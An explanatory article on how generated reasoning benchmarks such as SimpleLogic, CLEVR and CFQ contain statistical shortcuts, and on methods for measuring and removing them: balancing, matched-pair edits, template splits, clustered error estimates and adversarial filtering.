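A SimpleLogic problem consists of facts ("Alice is kind"), if-then rules ("If kind and calm, then brave") and one query ("Is Alice brave?"). The query is provable if it is one of the facts or follows from them by the rules. Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives, whose meanings don't matter, and at most four times as many rules as adjectives. Each rule has one to three conditions.

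A solver can apply every rule whose conditions are all among the facts, add the conclusions to the facts, and repeat until it derives the query or derives nothing new. The depth of a provable query is the number of rounds this takes, from 0 to 6. For an unprovable query, depth is roughly how far a search must go to rule out a proof.

Zhang and colleagues used a 12-layer version of BERT, an early language model. They first set its weights by hand so that each layer after the first performs one round, and this version solved every problem up to depth ten. The network is therefore large enough for the task, so if a trained BERT fails, it fails for some other reason.

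Drawing uniformly from all possible problems would be of little use, because nearly all of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues wrote two other samplers:

- *Rule-Priority* (RP) picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills them in at random, and then computes whether the query is provable.
- *Label-Priority* (LP) decides at random which adjectives are true of Alice, arranges them in layers, and then writes facts and rules that agree with those decisions.

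If LP has labeled Alice kind but not tall, and "kind" is one of the facts, it can't generate the rule "If kind, then tall". RP could generate that rule, which would make Alice tall. According to Zhang and colleagues, both samplers cover the whole range of problems and differ only in how often they produce each one. A model that has learned to deduce should do well on both.

They generated 560,000 problems with each sampler, with the same number at each depth, and trained one BERT on each set. The table gives percent accuracy on held-out problems.

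| Depth | Trained on RP, tested on RP | Trained on RP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on RP | Trained on LP, tested on LP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 66.9 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 53.0 | 99.9 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 54.2 | 99.9 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 59.5 | 99.7 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 65.6 | 99.7 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 69.2 | 99.0 |

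BERT trained on LP solves 99% of the deep LP problems, so they aren't too hard for it. On RP, the same model does worst at depth 2 and improves at greater depths, so a limit on the number of reasoning steps can't alone explain its errors.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT has not learned to reason. That conclusion seems too broad for the model trained on RP, which solved at least 96% of LP problems up to depth 3. Whatever it learned works on short proofs from both samplers but fails on long ones.

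A model trained on a mixture of RP and LP scored at least 95.6% at every depth on new problems from the mixture. Zhang and colleagues then changed LP slightly so that problems tend to have more alternative proofs. On this version, called LP*, the same model scored 98.1% at depth 0 but 55.2% at depth 6.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

The cue exists, as explained earlier, because an extra rule can create a proof but never destroy one. Logicians call this monotonicity. Suppose the only fact is that Alice is kind and the query is whether she is brave. The generator picks its rules at random from the six that lead from one of "kind", "calm" and "brave" to another. The query is provable if the problem contains "If kind, then brave", or both "If kind, then calm" and "If calm, then brave". Counting the possible selections gives these chances:

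| Number of rules | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query is provable | 0% | 17% | 40% | 65% | 87% | 100% | 100% |

If each number of rules is equally common, a solver that answers "provable" whenever a problem has at least three rules will be right 85% of the time without reading the rules.

In the RP data, the query was provable in 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues found the same upward trend in LP and under uniform sampling, though the curves differ. A designer could remove this pattern, for instance by padding unprovable problems with useless rules, but ordinary sampling won't remove it.

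The number of facts has a similar effect, because a fact is like a rule without conditions. Longer rules have the opposite effect, because a rule with three conditions is harder to trigger than a rule with one.

The strength and even the direction of such cues can depend on the sampler. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, rebuilt both samplers and measured the correlation between various features and provability. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

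| Feature | RP | LP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of rules | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Number of facts | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| Number of rules divided by number of facts | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Mentions of the query | 0.43 | −0.07 |
| Rules that have the query as their conclusion | 0.49 | 0.09 |

If a model learns from RP to answer "provable" when the text mentions the query often, this habit will not help it on LP. If it also learns that a larger number of facts makes "provable" more likely, that pattern will lead it to wrong answers on LP.

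### Removing one cue, and then several

To test whether BERT used the number of rules as a cue, Zhang and colleagues removed that cue from RP. They discarded problems until provable and unprovable queries were equally common at each number of rules. Unlike the balancing of CLEVR and GQA, their procedure also preserved the proportion of problems with each number of rules, so that long problems didn't become rare.

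That requirement makes the procedure expensive. Only 7.3% of the problems with 80 rules have an unprovable query, so getting 50 of them takes about 685 candidates, from which the designer keeps 100 problems. In general, if the more common answer has share *p*, the number of candidates per problem kept is

1 / (2(1 − *p*)).

Zhang and colleagues generated ten times the original data, or 5.6 million problems, and balanced only those with up to 80 rules, which make up 90% of RP. Going up to 110 rules would have taken more than a hundred times the original data. Accuracy at depth 6 was as follows:

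| Trained on | Tested on RP | Tested on balanced RP | Tested on LP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RP | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Balanced RP | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

The model trained on ordinary RP lost 7.2 points on the balanced problems. Zhang and colleagues say only its use of the rule count can explain this drop. But the model trained on balanced data also lost 2.6 points, so the balanced problems are probably a little harder in themselves. The first model's use of the rule count may explain only 4 or 5 points of its drop.

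Balancing the training data raised accuracy on LP by about 11 points. The model still scored 31 points below the one trained on LP, so most of the failure had other causes.

Removing several cues together is harder because their combinations predict the answer better than any one of them. Zhang and colleagues calculated the cost for one combination, adding a feature at a time:

| Problems with | Share provable | Candidates per problem kept |
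| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| and an average of 2.65 to 2.75 adjectives per rule or fact | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

These figures are minimums, since other combinations may be more lopsided. Zhang and colleagues' own figures don't quite support their claim that removing cues jointly is computationally infeasible for these three features. They generated 5.6 million problems in 20 hours on a 40-core machine. At that speed, generating 55.6 times the original data would take less than five days. A test needs far fewer items than a training set, and generating the 55,600 candidates for 1,000 test items would take about 12 minutes.

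Their stronger argument is that a designer can balance only the features they have listed, and nobody can list them all. Any two features can combine into a new one, and some features may be too complicated for a person to think of.

### Whether every correlation is a fault

Gardner and colleagues argue for removing as many of these correlations as possible. In what they call a competency problem, no single feature says anything about the answer. With two possible answers, this means that

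P(answer | feature) = 0.5

for every feature. Their reason is that the meaning of a text lies in how its parts combine, since even "amazing" can be sarcastic or follow a "not".

They test each feature for a departure from this ideal with

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*),

where *p̂* is the observed share of one answer among the *n* items with the feature, and *p*₀ is the share expected without a cue. The 2,322 RP problems with 80 rules give a *z* of about 41, and the 6,860 with 38 rules give −0.2. A designer who tests many features needs a high threshold, because some will look suspicious by chance. For the 28,000 different words in the inference dataset SNLI, Gardner and colleagues divided their significance level of 1% by 28,000, which requires a *z* of about 5. A very large number of words still exceeded it.

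Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing single features removes too little and balancing everything removes too much. Their example is a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
| --- | --- |
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word in the set occurs once with each label, so the set passes Gardner and colleagues' test. A model can still memorise the four word pairs, and it will then mislabel "not very good" because that phrase contains "very good". Removing this shortcut would require balancing the word pairs too, but every phrase would then need both labels, leaving nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing could remove every shortcut and keep the task.

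The same limit applies to SimpleLogic, where the facts, rules and query together determine the answer. Balancing the answers for each combination would require the same query to be both provable and unprovable from the same facts and rules.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some correlations are knowledge a model should have. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader with no further information should assume they are. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept, however, that balancing removes some shortcuts and can help models generalise.

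Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, adds that correlation is a poor sign of a harmful cue, because a feature can correlate with the label without affecting it, or affect it without correlating with it. He argues that since nearly every feature correlates with the label to some degree, identifying the harmful ones takes knowledge of the subject. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) likewise objects to making every correlated feature uninformative, because the correct label depends on some of them, such as the word "not".

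This objection is weaker for generated logic problems, because the designer knows a correct way to solve them. That method doesn't involve counting the rules, so balancing their number removes nothing that the test is meant to measure. It does involve looking for rules that have the query as their conclusion. If there are none and the query isn't a fact, the query is unprovable. The number of such rules has the strongest correlation in the RP column above, and part of that correlation is legitimate evidence. To remove the correlation completely, a designer would have to delete every problem that a solver can settle by noticing that no rule leads to the query.

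### Training on matched pairs

Vompa and Tammet avoided most of the drawbacks of discarding problems by editing them instead. For each training problem, they made a near-copy with the opposite answer. To make a provable query unprovable, their program removes rules or facts until the proof breaks, usually replacing each with a similar one that doesn't restore the proof. To make an unprovable query provable, it adds a rule that completes a proof and removes another rule with the same conclusion.

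In the combined RP data, the correlation between the number of rules and provability fell from 0.277 to 0.019. The correlation for rules that conclude the query fell from 0.486 to 0.131.

The edited copies are not balanced on their own. Their rule count has a correlation of −0.247, almost the reverse of that of the originals. Gardner and colleagues had predicted this kind of problem. They showed that edits produce unbiased copies only if they change the label about half the time, whereas Vompa and Tammet's edits are meant to change it every time. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that a model could learn to tell copies from originals and apply opposite shortcuts to the two groups.

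Their training experiments began with a small eight-layer model that answered without writing out steps. Trained on ordinary RP problems, it scored 87.9% on RP and 56.8% on LP, a failure much like BERT's. Adding the edited copies to the training data lowered its RP score to 55.7% and barely changed its LP score, at 58.2%, so the model learned almost nothing without the cues.

The copies helped once Vompa and Tammet also let the model read the whole problem in both directions and trained it on written proofs as well as direct answers. The copies then raised the average direct score on LP from 76.9% to 85.2%, and the gain was just as large with the same amount of training data. A 24-layer version reached 99.3% on LP and 100.0% on LP*, although it had trained only on RP. Its score fell to 70.0% on LP problems of depth 7 to 12, which were deeper than any in its training.

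These results are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Zhang and colleagues. A model can learn a method that also works on problems from another sampler, even though its training data still contain some cues.

### Testing on a second sampler

A designer who can't remove every cue can still test a model on problems from a second sampler to see whether it depends on the cues of the first. Writing a second sampler is much easier than listing every feature of the first. At least one sampler has to stay out of the training data, because BERT trained on both RP and LP did well on both but still failed on LP*. If the score drops, the designer also has to check that the new problems aren't just harder. In one such check, the LP-trained model scored 99% on the deepest LP problems.

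Vompa and Tammet made this comparison using open language models with about 30 billion parameters, without training them on problems from either sampler. Qwen 3 scored above 90% on both RP and LP when allowed to write out its steps. When the models had to answer immediately, accuracy on LP was no better than chance from depth 2 onwards, and accuracy on RP fell below 70% beyond depth 2. The failure without written steps probably has little to do with learned cues, since the models would have to carry out several rounds of deduction internally.

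In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, M. Roy and colleagues (2025) tested stronger models on SimpleLogic-style problems up to depth 11. They kept the sampler but changed the vocabulary, in one version replacing the adjectives with random character strings.

| Model | Adjectives | Random strings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 65% |

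The strings don't affect the logic, so Claude Opus 4.1's 28-point loss is a real weakness, but it may come from misreading or miscopying the strings rather than from a shortcut. GPT-5's perfect score rules out reliance on a cue like the rule count, which sometimes gives the wrong answer. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) also found that reasoning models are nearly perfect where everyday reasoning agrees with textbook logic. They did much worse at matching everyday reasoning where the two differ, which is a different failure from BERT's.

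A model trained on a generator's output can still learn shortcuts when it writes out its steps. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, show that such a model can fit its training data by using text outside the step it is working on, and then fail when that text changes. Like BERT, the model can represent the correct rule but learns a simpler one. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) reports that models trained on generated arithmetic skipped an intermediate step more often when one of the numbers in the problem made the answer easy to guess.

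Even reordering a problem's premises can serve as a second sampler. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes models that solved fixed-template arithmetic problems by treating every operation as if the order of the numbers didn't matter. Their accuracy collapsed when researchers shuffled the premises.

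## Holding out whole templates or only individual instances

Besides using a second sampler to change how often each kind of problem occurs, a designer can leave some kinds out of the training data altogether. This template split tests whether a model can handle a new pattern, whereas an instance split tests whether it can handle new values in a pattern it was trained on.

CLEVR holds out only individual instances. The test pictures are new, but the test questions come from the same 90 families as the training questions. According to Johnson and colleagues, about 12% of the distinct test questions also appear word for word in training, where they refer to other pictures.

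A template split still leaves cues that don't depend on the exact wording, such as description length in the red-cube example. If the test asks "Can you see a red cube?" instead of "Is there a red cube?", a model that has linked its answers to the exact sentences will fail, but one that answers "no" to longer descriptions will do as well as before. The gains on CounterBench after fine-tuning on CLadder may likewise come from a shared cue.

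### Familiar values in new combinations

A third kind of split falls between these two. Its test uses familiar templates and values but combines the values in new ways. CLEVR-CoGenT does this with shapes and colours. In its training pictures, every cube is grey, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder is red, green, purple or cyan. A second set of pictures swaps the two palettes. Spheres can be any of the eight colours in both sets.

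Johnson and colleagues trained their models on the first set and tested them on new pictures of both kinds. Their best model named the colour of cubes and cylinders correctly 85% of the time with the familiar palettes and 51% of the time with the swapped ones. Its accuracy on the colour of spheres hardly changed, so the new pictures were not harder in general. Its accuracy on the material of cubes and cylinders fell only from 90% to 81%.

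They conclude that the models learned strong colour biases and cannot overcome them. The first claim is convincing, since an object's shape ruled out half of the colours in training. The second goes too far for this model. If it had always chosen from the colours it had seen with each shape, it would have scored zero on the swapped pictures, and guessing among all eight colours would have scored 12.5%.

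Ordinary CLEVR pictures don't contain this cue, so CoGenT measures how readily a model picks up a perfectly reliable cue. Splitting the same pictures by instance would have shown only the 85%.

### A baseline that can only reuse old queries

Text-to-SQL systems translate English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) noticed that the usual test questions were new, but many of their SQL queries also appeared in training with different names or numbers. They called this a *question split* and compared it with a *query split*, in which they replaced names and numbers with placeholders and kept all questions with the same resulting query on the same side of the split. People wrote most of the questions, so the template here is the SQL query, not the English sentence.

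They also built a baseline that picks a query from its training data and fills the slots with words from the question, so it can't compose a query of its own. The table compares this baseline with a neural network that writes queries piece by piece and can copy words from the question.

| Dataset | Baseline, question split | Baseline, query split | Copying network, question split | Copying network, query split |
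| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advising (university courses) | 80% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| ATIS (flights) | 46% | 0% | 51% | 32% |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 57% | 0% | 71% | 20% |
| Restaurants | 95% | 0% | 100% | 4% |
| Scholar (research papers) | 52% | 0% | 59% | 5% |

The baseline's zeros follow from its design, so its scores on the question split are more informative. It scored up to 95% there, and would have scored 69% to 100% if it had always picked the right query and filled the slots correctly. A high score on the question split is therefore no evidence that a system can compose queries.

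The copying network could compose queries but often reused known ones. On 675 of the 705 test questions in the Advising query split, it produced a wrong query that matched another query in the dataset except for the names. Advising has 4,570 questions but only 211 distinct queries, so choosing a known query had worked well in training.

Scores on the two splits differ much less when few items share a template. Another dataset, Academic, has 196 questions and 185 distinct queries, and the copying network scored 81% on its question split and 74% on its query split. Generated tests, by contrast, usually have many items per template.

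### Templates that are nearly the same

A template split also depends on which items count as having the same template. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues repeated the comparison for flights and geography with logical formulas instead of SQL, and the choice of split made little difference. They suggest that the formulas encourage a model to learn how the parts combine. But the formulas also follow the wording more closely, so "what state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" have the same SQL query but different formulas. Near-duplicates like these could fall on both sides of the split, which could also produce this result.

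*Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) describes a similar leak. Earlier template splits hid only the values in a query, so two queries with the same structure counted as different templates if they used different columns. The paper's split also hides column names, leaving skeletons such as "select an attribute from a table where an attribute equals a number".

The clearest evidence that held-out templates can be too easy comes from *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019). Its dataset, CFQ, contains 239,357 questions about films, people and companies, generated from 443 rules and each paired with a database query. No two questions are the same after placeholders replace the names, so if names are the only slots, even a random split holds out whole templates. Three kinds of neural network scored between 97.4% and 98.5%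 on a random split.

Keysers and colleagues then held out combinations of rules. They call a single rule an *atom* and a combination of rules a *compound*. A good split should have the same atoms on both sides, about equally often, but different compounds. They measure the difference between the two sides with

*D* = 1 − Σ *pₖ*^α *qₖ*^(1−α),

where *pₖ* is the share of item *k* in training and *qₖ* is its share in the test. *D* is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sides have nothing in common. For atoms, α is 0.5. For compounds it is 0.1, which makes it matter most whether a compound occurs in training at all. Suppose there are only two compounds, and one of them makes up 90% of the test. If it makes up 10% of the training data, *D* is 0.15. If it never occurs there, *D* is 0.87.

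A program builds the split by adding questions one at a time to either side, keeping *D* at or below 0.02 for atoms and as high as possible for compounds. *D* reached about 0.7 for compounds, and the three networks scored between 14.9% and 18.9%.

On CFQ, holding out whole question patterns, with names and verbs replaced by placeholders, gave a compound divergence of only 0.005, and holding out query patterns gave 0.008. Divergence closely predicted accuracy in the same experiments, so these two template splits were probably almost as easy as the random split. CFQ has about 35,000 query patterns, so most held-out patterns must closely resemble some in training. GeoQuery has only 246 distinct queries, which may be why holding some of them out was so much harder.

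One question that all three networks got wrong was "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", where M0 and M1 stand for films. The training data had 1,432 questions with two verbs in this position and 909 with two objects, but none with both. The networks' query checked whether someone had directed both films but edited only the first.

These networks learned only from CFQ's training questions. CFQ has been public since 2019, so the training data of today's language models may include questions from both the training and test sets of every split.

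### New questions from familiar parts

Bahdanau and colleagues wrote seven new templates for CLOSURE using only constructions that CLEVR already has. For example, some CLEVR questions are about whether two objects have the same colour, and others describe an object by a property it shares with another, as in "another cube that is the same size as the brown cube". Some CLOSURE questions combine the two, which no CLEVR question does.

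A new template might simply be harder, so Bahdanau and colleagues compared each one with the most similar CLEVR template. They tested MAC, the reasoning network that Hudson and Manning later tested on GQA, first without training on CLOSURE and then after adding 36 examples of each new template to the CLEVR training data. The table shows MAC's results for five of the seven templates.

| New template | Closest CLEVR questions | New template | After 36 examples |
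| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is there an object with the same material as the one left of …? | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Is there an object behind the one with the same colour as …? | 98.8% | 76.8% | 95.6% |
| Does the other object of the same size have the same colour as …? | 99.2% | 65.3% | 80.7% |
| What colour is the object that is left of … and the same size as …? | 98.9% | 63.7% | 93.0% |
| How many are cubes, or spheres of the same size as …? | 95.3% | 75.2% | 91.3% |

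MAC's score did not drop on one template but fell 34 points on another, so an average over the templates would hide large differences. On the comparison questions in the third row, guessing "yes" or "no" would score about 50%, and MAC scored only 15 points more.

The scores also varied between training runs. Ten runs of MAC all scored close to 98.5% on CLEVR, but their scores on the fourth template had a standard deviation of 25 points. Networks with nearly the same score on the instance split therefore behaved very differently on a new template. A tester who trains only one network could easily draw the wrong conclusion from a template split.

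A drop on a new template may mean that the model lacks the skill, or only that it can't interpret the unfamiliar wording. Two other models in the study help separate these explanations. NS-VQA learns only to translate questions into programs, which fixed code then runs. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 33% on the template in the fourth row, so the fault was in the translation. Tensor-NMN has a learned component for each program step. When Bahdanau and colleagues gave it the correct programs, its accuracy still fell from 94% to 45% on the template in the last row. It didn't need to interpret the questions, so their wording can't explain that drop.

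MAC's large gains from only 36 examples suggest that it could already do much of what the new questions required. But some of the gain could come from a shortcut in the new templates, so a tester who uses this check needs further templates that the model hasn't seen.

### When the gap between training and test disappears

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how much a model gains from training on the test questions themselves. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. For each benchmark, they trained one copy of a model on the training questions and another on the test questions, then scored both on the test. These are the results for a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters:

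| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 88.4% | 91.1% | 91.8% |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 52.2% | 75.1% | 75.6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that unseen questions are no longer enough to test how well such models generalise. The evidence is strongest for HeadQA, where training added 23 points and access to the test questions added only half a point more. On GSM8K, training added about 3 points in total, which left little room for a gap.

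They contrast this with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written answers. Training on the test questions gave a clear advantage with that method. But on MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model that imitated the test answers scored 64.2%, lower than its score before fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning made the model worse, the comparison between the two methods is hard to interpret.

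A model that scores as well on the test questions as on the training questions may have learned a real skill or patterns that the two sets share. Holding out only individual instances can't distinguish between these.

Chen and colleagues also tested how far the gains carried over to less similar questions. They trained a model on 2,000 closely related maths problems and tested it on five sets of 80, from the most to the least similar. Training raised accuracy by 17.5 points on the most similar set, made almost no difference on the next two, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on the least similar set. That drop is only two problems out of 80, though they interpret it as harm from narrow training. Before training, the model scored 29% on the most similar set and 43% to 48% on the others, so training may have taught it to handle some peculiarity of the problems in the most similar set.

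### How much 5,000 instances are worth

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with slots, then generated 50 instances of each, for 5,000 items in total. For a model trained on the public GSM8K questions, these items are new instances of templates already represented in its training data.

Instances of one template are no more independent than questions about one scene. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction for prompts made from templates:

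effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of items, *m* is the number of instances per template, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two instances of the same template. ρ is 0 if the results are independent, and 1 if the model always gets a template's instances all right or all wrong. With ρ = 0.3, the divisor for GSM-Symbolic is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 5,000 items carry about as much information as 318 independent ones. For a model that scores 80%, the 95% margin of error is 4.4 points instead of 1.1.

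The assumed ρ of 0.3 is realistic. MGSM consists of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Miller found that its standard error was 1.88 times as large after allowing for the groups. Squaring that ratio gives a divisor of about 3.5, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.28.

The formula also shows how to spend a fixed budget. With ρ = 0.3:

| Templates | Instances of each | Items | Effective sample size |
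| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 318 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 1,351 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 2,273 |

The effective sample size can't exceed the number of templates divided by ρ, which is 333 for 100 templates, however many instances the designer adds. After about ten instances per template, only new templates increase it much.

The correction for clustering isn't always necessary. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the principle that the need for it depends on how the data were sampled. If a tester wants to know only how a model does on these 100 templates, the templates are not a sample, and the margin of error is about 1 point. If the templates represent school maths problems in general, the margin is 4.4 points.

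Mirzadeh and colleagues divided their items into 50 sets, each with one instance of every template. Scores on the best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points for the model Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. They took this as a sign that the models' reasoning is fragile, and wrote that the scores of a pupil who understood the maths would not vary this much.

Chance alone can produce differences of this size. For a model with 80% accuracy and ρ = 0.3, the standard deviation of a set's score is √(0.7 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 3.3 points. The best and worst of 50 such sets typically differ by about 4.5 standard deviations, or 15 points. The spread shows that the models solved some instances of a template and failed others, but the scores of a pupil who understood the method and made occasional slips could vary as much.

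The better evidence that the models had seen the original questions is that 21 of the 25 scored higher on the originals than on a typical new set. These 21 results aren't independent, because every model answered the same 100 originals, and the numbers in those questions may have been slightly easier.

A re-run in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 used ten instances of each template and computed confidence intervals by resampling whole templates. It also tested the original study's claim that an irrelevant remark in a question, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, can lower accuracy by up to 65%. On questions where an audit confirmed that the remark was irrelevant, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, which was indistinguishable from no change. Only 117 questions passed the audit, enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but possibly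 too few to detect a loss of a few points.

### Choosing and running a split

An instance split is enough if the model will only be used on patterns it trained on. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues argue that if a dataset covers everything users will ask of a database, an instance split, which they call a question split, measures what matters, whether the system can handle different phrasings. A benchmark meant to measure a general skill also needs a template split, and they recommend reporting both.

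Before splitting by template, the designer should group templates that pose the same problem. This is fairly easy because the generator stores the program behind each question. Templates with the same program belong on the same side of the split, even if their wording differs. If different programs are closely related, as in CFQ, the designer can hold out combinations of steps instead. Text-to-SQL researchers later went further and held out whole databases, according to *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022).

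Templates of very different sizes also cause problems. In WikiSQL, a large text-to-SQL dataset, a single pattern out of 488 accounts for more than half of the queries. The result of a template split would depend mainly on which side received that pattern. Limiting the number of items per template or giving every template equal weight in the score prevents this.

A single template split is also noisy. If a designer holds out 20 of 100 templates, with 50 instances each, the test has 1,000 items but an effective sample size of 64. The margin of error at 80% accuracy is almost 10 points, and this is probably an underestimate. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that clustered standard errors need about 50 clusters, because they tend to come out too low with fewer. In the simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave intervals of the right width at every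 sample size.

The designer can test on every template by cross-validating with all instances of a template in the same fold, as when folds are grouped by scene. Five folds require training five models.

To measure how much a model depends on having seen a template, the designer can set aside some instances of every template and train one more model on the rest, using the same number of items as for the other five. Both kinds of model then answer the reserved instances, and the designer takes the difference between their scores for each template. Because both answer the same items, a hard template lowers both scores and affects the difference much less. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can compute an interval for such a result by resampling whole clusters.

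Keysers and colleagues also recommend choosing a model's settings on a random split instead of on questions that resemble the held-out test, much as Si and colleagues advised for VQA-VS.

For a general-purpose language model, a template split controls only the tester's own training. Only templates that were never published, or were written after the model's training data were collected, are reliably new to it.

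## Removing exploitable questions from an existing benchmark

A designer who finds a shortcut in a generator can change the program and make new questions. That may be impossible if the code is private or lost, or too expensive, as with VSI-Bench, which needs videos of real rooms and measurements of the objects in them. Rerunning the old program would only reproduce the old patterns, so the remaining option is to delete questions. Anyone who saved a model's answers to the original test can then calculate the model's score on the smaller one without rerunning it.

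CLEVR and GQA also discard questions, but only to even out the answers within groups that their designers chose in advance. As the logic problems showed, nobody can list every cue, so the methods below use a trained model to find the questions to delete.

### Deleting in batches

Brown and colleagues' procedure, *Iterative Bias Pruning*, uses the bias scores described earlier, which measure how well a text-only probe answers each question after training on the others.

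1. Train the probe by cross-validation and score every question.
2. Delete a batch of the questions with the highest scores.
3. Train the probe again on the remaining questions and compute new scores.
4. Repeat until the deletions reach a set budget or no score exceeds a threshold.

The third step is necessary because every deletion changes which answers are common. Suppose a designer wants to delete 50 of 100 counting questions, which have only four different answers. The probe has learned to always give the most frequent answer, "2", so all the questions with that answer get the highest score.

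| | "2" | "3" | "4" | "5" | Best blind guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 53 | 27 | 12 | 8 | 53% |
| 50 deleted using the first scores | 3 | 27 | 12 | 8 | 54% |
| 50 deleted in batches of ten | 13 | 17 | 12 | 8 | 34% |

If the designer uses only the first scores, all the deleted questions have the answer "2", and "3" becomes as good a guess as "2" used to be. When the designer deletes questions in batches of ten instead, the probe switches to guessing "3" after the third batch, so the designer starts deleting questions with that answer too.

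The procedure also has to stop before it deletes questions that a probe gets right by luck. Deleting those can push blind scores below chance, as a filter did on one type of question in *OVO-S-Bench*.

### AFLite and the difference between easy and exploitable

Iterative Bias Pruning follows the same loop as an older algorithm, AFLite ("lightweight adversarial filtering"). *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite for a crowdsourced test of what pronouns refer to. A typical problem says a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and asks what "it" is. A twin sentence replaces "large" with "small", which changes the answer. The researchers set aside 6,000 of their 53,000 sentences to train a language model and filtered the rest. According to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), 12,282 of those remained.

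Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe the algorithm in detail and apply it to SNLI, the inference dataset. They first train the language model RoBERTa on a tenth of the data and use it to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers. In each round, they split these items at random 64 times, train a simple linear classifier on one part of each split and test it on the other. An item's score is the share of its tests that the classifier got right. They then delete up to 10,000 items that score at least 0.75, and stop when fewer than 10,000 items reach that score.

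They also tried AFLite on artificial data in which they had planted a shortcut. The two classes formed rings, which no straight line can separate, but 75% of the points carried extra numbers that revealed their class. On the most widely separated rings, filtering lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%. The accuracy of a classifier that can draw curved boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%, so the filter had removed most of the shortcut and left the task solvable.

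The results on SNLI are harder to interpret. The first two columns show the accuracy of RoBERTa models trained on each version of the data.

| Data | Both sentences | Hypothesis only | Humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of SNLI | 92.6% | 72.0% | 88.1% |
| A random sixth | 88.3% | 70.4% | 88.1% |
| The sixth that AFLite kept | 62.6% | 48.5% | 77.8% |

The random sixth shows that less training data explains only about 4 points of the 30-point drop. But human accuracy also fell by 10 points, which suggests that AFLite deleted many questions that were easy for legitimate reasons, as Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge. Its classifiers use information from both sentences, so they can't distinguish a question with a giveaway word from a simple one. Applied to logic problems, AFLite might mostly delete the short proofs. By contrast, the probe in Iterative Bias Pruning never receives the video,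 so any question it can answer reliably is exploitable in a test of vision.

The SNLI experiment also gives some evidence that deleting items in rounds works better than deleting them all at once. When Le Bras and colleagues deleted the same number of items in one pass, using the scores of a single model, RoBERTa reached 72.1% on the remaining items, compared with 62.6% after AFLite. Part of that difference may come from AFLite's use of many classifiers instead of one.

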